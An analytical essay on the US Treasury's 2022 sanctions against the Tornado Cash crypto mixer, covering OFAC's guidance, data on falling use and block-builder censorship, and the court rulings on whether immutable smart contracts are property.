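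The guidance treated the published code differently from the running service. Americans could copy the source code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks. They could also visit archived versions of the website, and the website itself if it came back. But they needed a license to send a transaction to or through the listed addresses, whatever its purpose.

OFAC said it would look favorably on license applications from people with money stuck in the pools, if the deposit predated the listing and involved no other sanctionable conduct. Applicants had to give OFAC the information they had used the software to hide, including the sending and receiving addresses, the amounts and the times.

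The permission to publish also applied only "absent additional facts", which OFAC did not explain. EFF (2023) wrote that the guidance made legal action against Green very unlikely, but criticized it for not addressing whether people could develop the code further or reuse parts of it in another mixer. This omission mattered to Green too, since EFF had said that he republished the code partly so that people could develop the technology. A programmer who fixed a bug in Green's copy was probably safe. But if TORN voters then adopted the fix for the official website, OFAC could have called the work a service to the listed entity, and the programmer could not have told from the guidance whether it would.

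GitHub restored the repositories later that month, and a discussion on the technology forum Slashdot (2022) shows that they were back by 24 September. Forkast reported that they were read-only, so visitors could view and copy the code but the project could not use the repositories to accept changes. This restriction closely fits OFAC's guidance, which had cleared the publication of existing code but had not addressed further work on it. Preston Van Loon, an Ethereum developer and one of the six users suing the Treasury, welcomed the progress and asked GitHub to reverse all its actions.

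The contested code was therefore unavailable in its original repository for between five and seven weeks. The restrictions on Circle and Infura stayed in place because their business involved transactions that OFAC still prohibited.

### The second designation, in November

On 8 November 2022, OFAC withdrew the August listing and issued a new one. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) describes the first designation as "wholly replaced". The contracts remained off limits to users, but the legal account of what OFAC had sanctioned changed a good deal.

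In the new listing, OFAC kept the cyber order as a legal basis and added the North Korea order. It argued that Tornado Cash had given material support to the North Korean government because Lazarus had used the contracts to hide stolen money. OFAC had sanctioned Lazarus in 2019 as an arm of North Korea's main intelligence agency, which is part of that government.

OFAC also changed its description of the target. In August, the Treasury had called Tornado Cash a mixer "that operates on the Ethereum blockchain", which could describe a program. In November, it called Tornado Cash an entity that provides mixing services through smart contracts. A new FAQ, quoted in WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'*, divided this entity into two parts. One consisted of the founders and associated developers, who had launched the service, built new features and promoted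 it. The other was the DAO, which voted on new features and put them into effect.

On this account, the contracts were tools that the organization used to govern itself, mix coins, attract users and make money for its users and developers. That wording gave the Treasury a better answer to two of the objections in the users' lawsuit. It identified a group of people who could count as a "person" under the executive orders, and it described the group as having a financial stake in the software. TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ 1095* describes the new designation as a reaction to the litigation, and the timing supports that.

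OFAC stated that it had not designated any individual founder, developer, DAO member or user "at this time". This supports Edge's objection to the account suspensions, but it offers developers little reassurance. A company could lawfully hire a founder for unrelated work, but it could not pay for work on Tornado Cash. The company would have to distinguish between the two kinds of work, and OFAC had reserved the option of designating the founder later.

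According to Willett, the number of Ethereum addresses rose from 38 to 53. OFAC did not distinguish between contracts that TORN voters could change and contracts that nobody could change. Blockworks reported that Peter Van Valkenburgh, research director of Coin Center, which had brought its own lawsuit, wrote on Twitter that the new listing did not change its strategy. The developers and the DAO had no more power over the main pools in November than in August, so users could still argue in court that those pools were nobody's property.

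## What the sanctions did to use of the software

The pool contracts kept running throughout the sanctions, but most people stopped using them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted deposits and withdrawals in the four Ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Deposits averaged 1,184 a week before 8 August 2022 and 307 a week afterwards, a fall of 74 percent. Withdrawals fell by 69 percent, and the number of new depositing addresses fell from about 297 a week to about 70.

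*Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compared the 957 days of the sanctions with the 966 days before them. Deposits fell by 72 percent, from 150,403 to 42,753, and the number of depositing addresses fell by 77 percent.

Some published figures are higher, mostly because they describe the first weeks. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that nine in ten deposits had stopped within two months and that use then settled at about a quarter of its old level. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that use of Tornado Cash's pools on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, fell by more than 90 percent within a month.

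### Other possible causes of the fall

Cryptocurrency prices were falling in 2022, so people may have had less money to move. Brownworth and colleagues adjusted for prices when they studied the value of TORN, but not when they compared use before and after the listing.

Bitquery's figures suggest that the price of Ether played a small part in the fall in use. The average price, calculated by dividing the dollar value of deposits by the amount of Ether deposited, fell from about $4,070 in the last quarter of 2021 to $2,330 in the second quarter of 2022. Over the same period, the number of deposits rose from 14,662 to 22,498 a quarter, the highest level before the sanctions. Use then collapsed on three blockchains in the week of the designation.

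Fear of the law is harder to separate from the other events of that week. The website went offline, infrastructure companies cut off access, some exchanges began blocking transactions, and Dutch authorities arrested a developer. Users may have stopped depositing because they feared a penalty or because they did not know how to reach the contracts without the website, and the studies provide no way to distinguish between these reasons.

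Blockchain data also doesn't show which users were American. Most foreigners could lawfully keep using the pools, so the remaining use doesn't measure how many people broke the law.

Seven of the ten biggest relayers left and never came back, and the timing of some exits hints that fear mattered. Bitquery found that three of the largest processed their last withdrawal within days of the announcement, one of them on the day itself. Losing customers would probably have taken longer to drive them out.

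### How Ethereum's block producers responded

A Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal takes effect only when it is in a block, a batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger about every twelve seconds. Since late 2022, most blocks have passed through three parties, any of which can keep Tornado Cash transactions out. A builder chooses the transactions and assembles the block. A relay checks the block, identifies its builder to a validator, and tells the validator how much the block pays. The validator, whom the network picks at random, then proposes the best-paying block without first seeing its contents.

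By mid-October 2022, more than half of new Ethereum blocks appeared to exclude the sanctioned addresses, as Haig reported in *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. The share peaked at about 80 percent that November. As validators switched to relays that did not filter out these addresses, it fell to roughly 70 percent, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend*, and later to 27 percent, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*.

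These percentages count all blocks produced under a filtering policy, whether or not a Tornado Cash transaction was pending. Brownworth and colleagues estimate that only around 1 percent of all blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction.

A transaction that some block producers exclude stays pending until a willing producer includes it. If a share *s* of blocks exclude it, the average wait is 1/(1 − *s*) blocks. At 80 percent that is five blocks, or one minute, and at 27 percent it is about 16 seconds. Even at 99 percent it would be only 20 minutes.

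Brownworth and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe the measured delays as a matter of seconds, and *Estimating inclusion delays for censored transactions* gives a median wait of 23.02 seconds for 133 sanctioned transactions on 1 February 2023. Such a delay hardly matters to someone who leaves money in a pool for days.

Relays that promised to filter out sanctioned transactions mostly did so. Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* that all of these relays let some sanctioned transactions through, but far fewer than other relays did. Many of the lapses came just after OFAC changed its list. For example, when OFAC added addresses on 8 November 2022, the relay run by the firm Flashbots took two days to update its own list.

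Builders became more important in August 2023, when a Texas court upheld the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions toward the end of that month. In December, four of the five biggest builders were excluding them, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's 'Censorship' Problem Is Getting Worse* (2023). Titan, which built 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still included. If Titan alone had accepted them, the average wait would have been about nine blocks, or just under two minutes. If Titan had also stopped, users would have depended on small builders and on validators who assemble their own blocks.

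Brownworth and colleagues conclude that builders cooperate once the law is clear. The timing supports this, but the statistics support it only weakly. Across all builders, the drop in inclusion of Tornado Cash transactions after the ruling is significant only at the 10 percent level. The drop becomes large when they exclude two builders, Titan and Faith, but they excluded those two because both had kept including the transactions.

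Liu and colleagues studied the whole sanctions period and found three leading block builders that refused transactions dealing directly with the Tornado Cash pools. The strictest included none in the 734,343 blocks it produced. But all three checked only for the listed addresses and accepted transactions from people whose money had just come out of Tornado Cash.

Validators did less to exclude Tornado Cash transactions. The two largest, which proposed 40 percent of blocks in the New York Fed data, regularly proposed blocks containing them. Some smaller validators never did, so refusing was possible. Even a validator who cannot see a block's contents can choose to use only relays that filter out these transactions. The operators of Ethereum's other computers could also have rejected the blocks, which would have split the ledger, but none tried.

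Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions had lower fees than other blocks, and Brownworth and colleagues infer that those who included the transactions acted on principle rather than for money. This doesn't quite follow, because a builder with spare room in a block earns a little more by adding a Tornado Cash withdrawal, even if such blocks tend to have lower fees overall. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives* gives a commercial explanation, in which small builders collect the transactions that large builders refuse and use the fees to outbid them.

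### Fewer users and weaker privacy

The sanctions did more damage to privacy than to access. A withdrawal could come from any deposit on a public list, and old deposits stay on that list even after they are withdrawn. But by Cristodaro and colleagues' totals, users had withdrawn about 95 percent of all deposits ever made in the Ether pools by June 2025, so an observer trying to trace a new withdrawal would look first at recent deposits. A user who waited a week to withdraw had about 1,200 newer deposits across the four pools as cover before the sanctions, and about 300 afterwards.

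The large pools were affected most. In the 100 ETH pool, a single thief could supply most of the recent deposits. On 8 August 2024, an address tied to the Nomad theft deposited 14,509 of the 14,582 ETH that went into Tornado Cash that day. Anyone who saw large withdrawals soon afterwards would naturally suspect the thief, so an innocent user withdrawing at the same time would look suspicious.

Cristodaro and colleagues compare the loss of users to a bank run, because each departure gives those who remain another reason to leave. A downloaded AI model, by contrast, works just as well no matter how few people run it.

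The strength of the feedback is less clear. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ether pools lost over two thirds of their contents within 18 months and that balances kept falling even after the delisting. This does not fit their own totals, in which deposits minus withdrawals leave about 148,000 ETH in the pools in June 2025. Bitquery's balances drop from about 214,000 ETH to 88,000 by the end of September 2022, then climb slowly to 146,000 by March 2025. A strong feedback loop would have kept deposits falling, but they reached their low of about 3,000 in the last quarter of 2022 and mostly stayed around 4,000 a quarter after that.

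Brownworth and colleagues found more unclaimed deposits after the sanctions than before in every Ether pool except the largest, and concluded that Tornado Cash remained viable. But their pre-sanctions average includes 2020, when the pools were new and nearly empty. Many of the later deposits also came from a smaller group of addresses, so the number of depositors did not grow in proportion to the number of deposits.

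### Thieves, and the move to other mixers

Chainalysis concluded that sanctions on decentralized services discourage use but don't stop it, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Thieves seem to have been harder to discourage than other users. Liu and colleagues found 60 major attacks on Ethereum in which the attackers laundered the proceeds. In 47 of these, or 78 percent, the attackers relied mainly on Tornado Cash. Without the same count for earlier years, though, this figure doesn't show whether attackers used it less than before.

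The deposit totals don't settle whether criminal use fell, either. Chainalysis had tied almost 30 percent of earlier deposits to illicit actors. At 30 percent, that would be about 1.05 million of the 3.49 million ETH deposited before the sanctions. All users together deposited 1.01 million ETH while the sanctions were in force, so criminals could have been using Tornado Cash about as much as before if nearly every legitimate user had left. Some legitimate users surely stayed, so criminal use probably fell too, but by less than legitimate use.

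Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, found that the share of depositors who had funded their wallets from a centralized exchange fell from about 14 percent before the sanctions to under 3 percent afterwards. These exchanges usually check their customers' identities. The share funded from addresses with unknown owners rose from 76 to 95 percent. This is consistent with many law-abiding users leaving, but it is weak evidence about any one depositor. Exchanges had begun blocking Tornado Cash transactions, so an honest user also had a reason to pass money through another wallet first.

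According to Wu and Bear, some thieves did move to other mixers, which authorities then sanctioned or seized, and later to decentralized exchanges and to bridges, services that move money between blockchains. They write that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by 2025. That may be true of some groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the 47 cases, and the proceeds of large thefts have gone through Tornado Cash since. On 23 July 2026, whoever had attacked the trading service Drift put $44 million through the mixer in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

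Lawful users could instead use Railgun, a privacy tool that OFAC had not listed. From May 2023, it checked deposits against blacklists of stolen and sanctioned money and let users prove that their funds had passed. Wu and Bear found that Railgun's share of transactions made through Ethereum privacy tools rose from 13 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025.

But the market Railgun came to dominate had shrunk. Average daily transactions across all these tools were 48 percent lower during the sanctions than before, so Railgun did not absorb all the users who left Tornado Cash. Part of the missing activity had moved to cheaper secondary networks built on top of Ethereum, which carried nearly half of mixer volume by 2025. The rest of the decline probably includes people who stopped using mixers.

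### Use since the delisting

The appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024, but use of Tornado Cash barely changed over the winter. OFAC removed it from the SDN list on 21 March 2025, and in April deposits rose by 69 percent and the number of depositing wallets more than doubled. Users, unlike the builders in 2023, seem to have waited for the delisting. The pools' code did not change between March and April, so the increase is the best evidence that legal risk had kept people away, although some exchanges may have relaxed their blocks at the same time.

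Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound in their charts. Their data end on 19 June 2025, and the early recovery is easy to miss on a scale that includes the peaks of 2021 and 2022. Bitquery's figures for the four Ether pools run to 12 August 2026.

| Period | Deposits | ETH deposited | ETH held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022, the last full quarter before the sanctions | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
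| October–December 2022, the low point for deposits | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| January–March 2025 | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
| April–June 2025 | 9,520 | 195,035 | 153,816 |
| October–December 2025 | 17,488 | 323,238 | 316,375 |
| April–June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |
| 1 July–12 August 2026 | 15,391 | 145,099 | 273,302 |

Tornado Cash received 11,419 deposits in July 2026, its busiest month ever. But 65 percent of them went into the 0.1 ETH pool and made up only 0.6 percent of the money deposited. The Drift attacker supplied roughly a fifth of the Ether deposited that month. The number of depositors is still about a third below its old peak, by Bitquery's count.

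Deposits are also more concentrated, with the hundred largest depositing wallets now supplying 42 percent of the Ether, up from 24 percent before the sanctions. On 5 November 2025, the largest day on record, 106,940 ETH went into the pools, about a third of the quarter's total. Most of it came from sixteen new wallets that somebody had funded in the same pattern and started using within three hours.

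DL News reported a similar burst of deposits in late 2025 from nearly two dozen addresses that a security researcher linked to one entrepreneur. It noted that such deposits make it harder for smaller users to hide. Someone using the 100 ETH pool today may have less anonymity than in early 2022, even though the pools hold more money.

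## The court rulings of 2023 and 2024 on whether code is property

Six Tornado Cash users sued in federal court in Texas in September 2022 to overturn the sanctions, and Coin Center sued in Florida a month later. According to Willett, one of the Texas plaintiffs, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had turned to it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address. Both sets of plaintiffs argued that IEEPA did not give OFAC the power to block the software. They also brought constitutional claims, which both trial courts rejected.

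### The Treasury's wins in Texas and Florida

Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023. Under older case law in his circuit, courts had to accept an agency's application of its own regulations in national security matters unless it was plainly inconsistent with those regulations. Pitman therefore had to decide only whether OFAC's definition of property could plausibly cover the pools, not whether they were really property. Skadden's *Court Victory for Treasury and Indictment* (2023) places his ruling in a long line of cases in which federal courts deferred to OFAC.

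On the first element, the person, Pitman relied on the word "association" in OFAC's definition of an entity. He used the dictionary definition, a body of people who have combined for a common purpose, and found that the founders, the developers and the DAO fit it. The founders and developers did research and published code, and the DAO approved changes. Together they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set the terms on which relayers earned money.

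In their *Tornado Cash Summary Judgment Reply* (2023), the users objected that the Treasury's definition included everyone who held a TORN token, even if they had never combined with anyone for any purpose. Pitman compared these people to shareholders who never vote, whose absence does not stop a company from existing. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a company exists once someone registers it, whatever its shareholders do. An unregistered association exists only if its members have joined together, which was the point in dispute. Pitman had better evidence of an association in the people who did vote, write code and spend the fund.

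Pitman relied on the phrase "contracts of any nature whatsoever" in OFAC's list of what counts as property. He classed smart contracts as a kind of unilateral contract, in which one side makes an offer to the world and anyone can accept it by doing something, as with a reward for a lost dog. The users had compared the pools to vending machines to show that they work without human help. Pitman reasoned that a vending machine is also a standing offer, which a customer accepts by paying. Tornado Cash had published and advertised the code so that people would use it, and in his view it did not matter that nobody could alter the code afterwards.

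The last element is an interest in the property, which OFAC's regulations define as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Pitman found such an interest in the relayer fees. He cited a decision that Hamas had an interest in a charity's property because the charity raised money for Hamas. The users argued that a power company profits from hot weather without having a property interest in the weather. Pitman replied that the company owns its equipment and transmission rights, and he thought the smart contracts were more like those.

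He treated all the contracts alike, but the fees came through the relayer registry, which TORN voters could change, while the pools charged nothing. Tornado Cash could have had an interest in the registry without having one in the pools.

Coin Center's case avoided this confusion because it challenged only 29 of the 91 listed addresses, those of the core contracts that nobody could upgrade, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Coin Center's Tornado Cash OFAC Sanctions Lawsuit Dismissed Due to DAO Structure*. (Willett's figure of 53 counts only Ethereum addresses.) Judge T. Kent Wetherell II nevertheless ruled for the Treasury on 30 October 2023. Extracts from his opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* show that he knew users could withdraw without a relayer.

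Wetherell found that the foreign interest lay in the price of TORN. He reasoned that more users make the mixer more effective and therefore more popular, which raises the value of the tokens that the founders, developers and DAO hold. As evidence, he noted that TORN had substantial value before the relayer fees began in March 2022. He also rejected the claim that OFAC had acted arbitrarily. According to CryptoSlate's *Court dismisses Coin Center’s Tornado Cash lawsuit against US Treasury*, he pointed to evidence of North Korean laundering and to the licenses that OFAC offered people with money in the pools.

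Wetherell's theory of interest has no obvious limit. A listed company that sells English textbooks gains when more people want to learn English, but nobody would say it has an interest in the language. The Blockchain Association (2023), a trade group that supported Coin Center's appeal, argued that the law distinguishes people who have a right or expectation in property from people who merely gain from it. It also argued that the founders had abandoned the pools in 2020, and that any gains by individual TORN holders did not belong to the organization OFAC had listed.

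An earlier case that Pitman discussed supports this criticism. In 1992, a federal appeals court refused to find that Iraq had an interest in money that an American supplier had received under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay. The government argued that the supplier had broken its contract, so Iraq might have a claim to the money. If that possible claim was too remote, a hope that a token's price will rise seems even more remote. Pitman could distinguish the Iraqi case because he thought the relayer fees were a much more direct benefit, but Wetherell's theory did not depend on those fees.

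### The appeal after *Loper Bright*

The users in Texas appealed in September 2023. Since 1984, under a Supreme Court decision called *Chevron*, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In June 2024, while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

On 26 November 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously ruled against the Treasury. Writing for the court, Willett held that Pitman had been wrong to give OFAC's definition of property "heightened deference", and that the court had to interpret the statute itself.

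*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, but Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term, and IEEPA expressly authorizes the president to issue regulations "prescribing definitions". The Treasury could therefore argue that Congress had left the meaning of "property" to OFAC. Willett noted the exception in a footnote but did not decide whether it applied. He held that the Treasury lost under both the ordinary meaning of the statute and OFAC's own definition.

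OFAC could still rewrite its definition of property to name self-executing software, then argue in another circuit that Congress authorized the change. A court there would have to decide whether the word "property" in the statute limits what the regulation can cover. Willett would surely say it does, because he found that the pools fell outside the statute before he turned to the regulation.

### Why the pools were not property

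Willett began with the ordinary meaning of "property" when Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. A 1979 law dictionary defined it as everything that is or may be "the subject of ownership". He found the same idea in a 1960 Supreme Court decision and even in the Treasury's own brief. The Treasury argued that an owner doesn't need absolute control, and cited *Marsh v. Alabama*, a 1946 case in which a company that owned a town could not ban someone from handing out leaflets there. Willett agreed, but said that an owner must have at least some control.

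Willett put most weight on the right to exclude, which the Supreme Court has called one of the most essential parts of ownership. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools. During the sanctions, they stayed open to anyone with an internet connection, including the North Korean hackers the Treasury was trying to stop. By contrast, he accepted that someone could own contracts that the developers could still disconnect.

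Willett's test depends on whether anyone still has power over the running program, not on what the code does or whether anyone has published it. If the 100 ETH pool had an operator who could replace the verifier, that operator could stop all withdrawals by installing a verifier that rejects every proof. By Willett's reasoning, that version of the pool could be property, while an otherwise identical version without such an operator could not, even though users would see no difference between them on an ordinary day.

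Willett's mistake about when the operator gave up this power does not affect the result, because OFAC listed the pools more than two years later. By his reasoning, the eight pools that never had an operator were nobody's property from the moment they went onto the blockchain.

The Treasury's fallback argument relied on OFAC's long list of examples of property. Willett read the list using two traditional rules of interpretation: a word takes its meaning from the words around it, and a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the specific items before it. People can own money, ships, leases and the other specific items, so he concluded that "contracts", "services" and "any other property" must also refer to things that people can own. Adding "any" before "property" does not extend the term to things that are not property.

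**Contracts.** Willett held that the pools are not contracts, although they are called smart contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties. When a business controls a mixer, the customer makes an agreement with the business and the software carries it out. A user of an immutable pool has no one to make an agreement with. Pitman had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, change its prices or unplug it, and no one has that control over the pools.

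Willett added that if the developers had ever made an offer to users, they revoked it when they made the code immutable. This is hard to accept. If the owner of a vending machine throws away the key and leaves town, the machine still sells drinks at the advertised price, so it would be strange to say that the owner has withdrawn the offer. The argument that the contract lacks a second party is stronger. If a pool failed to pay out, its developers could not make it pay, and they probably never promised to.

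The Treasury also cited state laws on smart contracts, including a Tennessee statute under which a contract does not lose its legal force just because a smart contract carries it out. Willett read such laws as covering agreements between people who use software to perform them, rather than agreements with the software itself. He similarly distinguished the court decisions that Pitman had relied on. They involved several parties, or the judges had not yet tested the plaintiffs' description of the software, and none suggested that the code was immutable.

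The Treasury defined a service as a useful act done for someone else's benefit, usually for a fee. Willett answered that such a service involves human effort, and the pools use none. He called the pools tools that people use to provide a service. He added that a client can own the right to a lawyer's work without owning the lawyer.

The argument about services is probably the weakest part of the opinion. Companies sell many services, such as web hosting, that run for long periods without human effort. A better distinction is that a hosting company has obligations to its customers and can cut them off, and nobody has that relationship with users of the pools. On this view, though, the argument about services adds little to the argument about control.

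Finally, the Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts much as an inventor profits from a patent, and OFAC's definition of property includes patents and copyrights. Willett answered that patents and copyrights have owners, even though they are not physical things, whereas nobody can own the pools. He added that Tornado Cash did not profit from the pools. Relayers and some TORN holders could earn fees through the registry, but the Treasury had no evidence that any foreign national had locked up TORN to receive them, or that the sanctioned organization itself received any.

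This last finding conflicts with Pitman's finding that the DAO received a regular stream of revenue. The disagreement is partly about who the DAO is. The registry paid fees to people who had locked up TORN to vote. If those people together are the DAO, then it received the fees, but if the DAO is a separate organization with its own treasury, it is much less clear that it received anything. Willett did not have to settle this, because he thought profit could at most show an interest in the contracts, not that they were property.

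He also noted that the Treasury, in the memorandum justifying the sanctions, had not compared the contracts to patents. Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so the Treasury could not add the comparison later.

Willett did not discuss whether anyone held a copyright in the code. Programmers who release open-source code usually keep the copyright and give everyone permission to use it, so Tornado Cash's developers may well own something on OFAC's list. But a copyright would give them rights over copies of the text, not control of the program running on Ethereum, so they could not use it to close a pool or refuse a withdrawal.

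### What OFAC could still block

Willett decided only one of the three elements, whether the code was property. The court expressly took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an entity or has an interest in the pools. The users had not appealed the loss of their constitutional claims. The table shows how the ruling affected OFAC.

| Target | Could OFAC still block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A founder, developer or relayer | Yes, if the person meets the terms of an executive order | The ruling limits what counts as property, not which people OFAC can list |
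| The DAO, or a wider Tornado Cash organization | Undecided | Pitman found an association, and the appeals court did not rule on it |
| Contracts that someone can change | Probably | Someone can own them, but OFAC must still show a foreign interest |
| Pool contracts that nobody can change | No | They are not property |
| A listed hacker's own money | Yes | Money is property wherever the hacker keeps it |

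The ruling gives developers less protection than it gives their software. According to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, it leaves the Justice Department's power to investigate and prosecute people and organizations largely untouched.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the decision voided the entire listing. The court told Pitman to grant the users' motion but did not say what should happen to the entry on the SDN list. Steptoe's *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry, the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions* takes the order to mean that the whole designation was void. The title of Levin, McDonald and colleagues' *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* also suggests a broad reading. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024)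 says the court left the designation of Tornado Cash itself in place.

Both readings have some support in the opinion. The users had challenged OFAC's power to designate Tornado Cash at all, so an order to grant their motion could mean that the entire listing was invalid. But the narrow reading fits Willett's reasoning better, because he addressed only the immutable contracts and accepted that people can own the others. It would have left Americans free to use the pools directly while the registry, the governance contract and the website stayed off limits.

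The last row of the table raises a problem that Willett did not address. OFAC had traced 2,000 ETH from a Lazarus theft into Tornado Cash, where it was deposited in batches of 100. Whoever holds the note for a deposit can withdraw it, so a deposit still in a pool is worth something to Lazarus. Willett wrote that nobody can control the Ether in the pools. That is true of the developers, but a depositor with a note has some control. OFAC could argue that Lazarus has property inside the pool and that Americans who use the same pool are dealing in it.

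The argument has difficulties because an American's withdrawal does not reduce what Lazarus can take out, and nobody can tell who owns which coins in the pool. The argument would also make a pool's legal status depend on who had used it recently. Still, OFAC could make it without claiming that the code is property, so the ruling does not clearly exclude it.

### Whether the ruling rewards giving up control

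Suppose one developer builds a mixer with an emergency switch to stop thieves from using it, and another builds a mixer and throws away the keys on the first day. Under the ruling, OFAC can probably block the first mixer, if a foreign person has an interest in it, but not the second, which nobody can close to criminals. A developer who wants to avoid sanctions therefore has a reason to build the more dangerous version. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) treats the line between the two kinds of contract as something developers now have to plan around.

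Willett acknowledged "real-world downsides" to leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority, but said only Congress could fix them. IEEPA predates the modern internet, and he did not think judges should update it.

In November 2023, a year before the ruling, the Treasury asked Congress for explicit authority under IEEPA to designate "blockchain nodes or other elements of cryptocurrency transactions". The Blockchain Association cited this proposal as a sign that OFAC lacked the power. That is weak evidence, because an agency facing lawsuits may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. But the proposal does show that the Treasury saw legislation as a way to close the gap.

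A different reply is that developers lose a lot by giving up control. They can no longer fix a bug, add a fee or stop a theft, and users may stay away from software that nobody can repair. This reply has some force in general, but Tornado Cash is a poor example. Its developers kept a financial stake through TORN after they made the main pools immutable, and the pools became very popular, partly because nobody could interfere with them.

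The ruling leaves in place the personal threat to developers, which is a stronger deterrent. It matters most to people who live in the United States, travel there or keep money there. Someone who publishes code anonymously from a country that won't cooperate with American prosecutors has much less to fear.

Opponents of the sanctions also argued that blocking such software is pointless. The Blockchain Association wrote that the sanctions thwarted only law-abiding Americans, because the hackers could keep using the pools. The data on use do not fully support this, because the fall in deposits probably left thieves with fewer deposits to hide among. So sanctions on a program that nobody controls can have an effect. This is a reason for Congress to consider extending the law, but it doesn't show that the pools were property under the law as it stood.

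### Other ways to read the statute

The Treasury's supporters can also object that Willett read a deliberately broad statute too narrowly, since Congress wrote "any property" and "any interest" and courts had interpreted these words generously for decades. But the main precedents Pitman cited for this breadth were about interests. In the Hamas case, the judges asked how closely a foreign group had to be connected to a charity's funds, and nobody doubted that the funds were property. These precedents help the government once it has identified some property, but the Tornado Cash users disputed that it had.

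A more promising criticism is that people can own things they barely control. The company in *Marsh v. Alabama* still owned its streets, although it could not stop a woman from handing out leaflets there. But it could have sold the town or closed a shop. The pools' developers have no comparable power. They cannot sell the pools, because a buyer would get nothing that other people do not already have.

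The DeFi Education Fund (2023), which supported the users' appeal, argued for the same result without relying on the meaning of property. It said that IEEPA does not cover purely domestic transactions. When an American moves her own Ether through a pool to another of her own addresses, she gives nothing to a foreigner and receives nothing from one.

The statute's history supports the general principle. In 1917, Congress let the president restrict certain transactions in an emergency, but not those wholly within the United States. It removed this limit in 1933 so that President Roosevelt could close the banks during the Depression. When Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977, it left out the power over purely domestic transactions, as the Supreme Court noted in 1984.

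The group also relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 case about lawsuits by Americans against Iran. The Supreme Court held that such lawsuits were not in themselves transactions involving Iranian property, even though a winning plaintiff might later collect from Iranian assets. IEEPA therefore did not authorize the president to suspend them. (The Court upheld the suspension anyway, on other grounds, which makes the case a less complete victory for limits on presidential power than the group's brief suggests.)

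The weak point of the domestic argument is that most users involved other people in their transactions. If a relayer is foreign, or if some of the registry's fee goes to foreign TORN holders, the government can point to a foreign interest in that payment. The DeFi Education Fund replied that relayers were optional, and that any domestic transaction would become foreign if someone added a foreigner to it. This is a good answer for someone who withdraws without a relayer, but it is less convincing for the 84 percent of transactions that used one.

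Willett did not adopt this argument, but it could matter if another court rejects his definition of property. The government would then have to prove a foreign interest in each kind of transaction it wanted to ban. The Blockchain Association's fallback arguments included the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it greatly expands its authority, and the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute against the government. Lenity could apply even in a civil case because IEEPA carries criminal penalties.

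### Later treatment of the ruling

Federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi must follow the Fifth Circuit's interpretation. Courts elsewhere can adopt or reject it. The Treasury did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the justices have never considered whether immutable code is property.

Coin Center's appeal ended without a second appeals court opinion. On 3 July 2025, after OFAC had taken Tornado Cash off the SDN list, the Eleventh Circuit vacated Wetherell's decision and ordered the Florida court to dismiss the case. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* describes the order as a one-page mandate that ended the last remaining case over the designation. The judgment based on Wetherell's theory of interest therefore no longer stands, but the Eleventh Circuit did not endorse Willett's view. A lawyer who challenges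 similar sanctions in New York, for example, can cite one favorable appeals court decision and will not face a contrary one about Tornado Cash.

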